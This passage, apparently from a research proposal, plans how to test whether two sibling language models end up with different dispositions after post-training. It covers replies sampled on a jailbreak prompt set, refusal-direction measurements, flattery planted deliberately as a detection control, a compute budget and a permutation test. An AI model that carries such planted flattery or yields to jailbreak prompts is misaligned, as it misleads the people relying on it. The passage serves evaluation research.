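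3. Sample 20 replies of up to 512 tokens from all 20 models on 3,212 prompts, the size of Chang's jailbreak set. The set should include prompts for all three behaviors. This comes to 33 million tokens, or just under an hour, per model.
4. Have one judge label all the replies, and check 400 of them by hand.
5. Record activations and next-token probabilities on the same prompts, and compute KL, CKA and projections onto each model's refusal direction.
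6. Give the eight versions of A and B identical further training on 60,000 preference pairs, then sample and judge again.

| Step | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Six more post-training runs | 50 |
| Planted behaviors and controls | under 1 |
| Sampling from 20 models | 18 |
| Judging, if it takes as long as sampling | 18 |
| Activations and probabilities | 2 |
| Further training and retesting | 20 |

The total is about 110 GPU-hours, or $330, plus a day for someone to label replies. For a 70B model, compute would cost roughly 70 times as much, or $23,000.

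A useful significance test needs at least four versions of each sibling. There are 35 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four. If the actual division into A and B gives the largest gap between similarity within groups and similarity between groups, the p-value is 1/35, or 0.029. With three versions of each, there are only ten divisions, so the p-value can't go below 0.1. The developer should also choose one main metric in advance, because eight independent metrics, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, would have a 21% chance of at least one false alarm.

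A significant result would show that these two base models lead to different dispositions after this post-training. Showing that their final data caused the difference would require several new branches for each kind of data.

If a metric finds no difference between A and B, the planted behaviors show how large a difference it could have missed. A metric that detected flattery at a quarter of full strength can rule out a difference of about that size, at least for flattery on similar prompts. If it missed flattery even at full strength, then finding no difference between A and B is not evidence that they behave alike.
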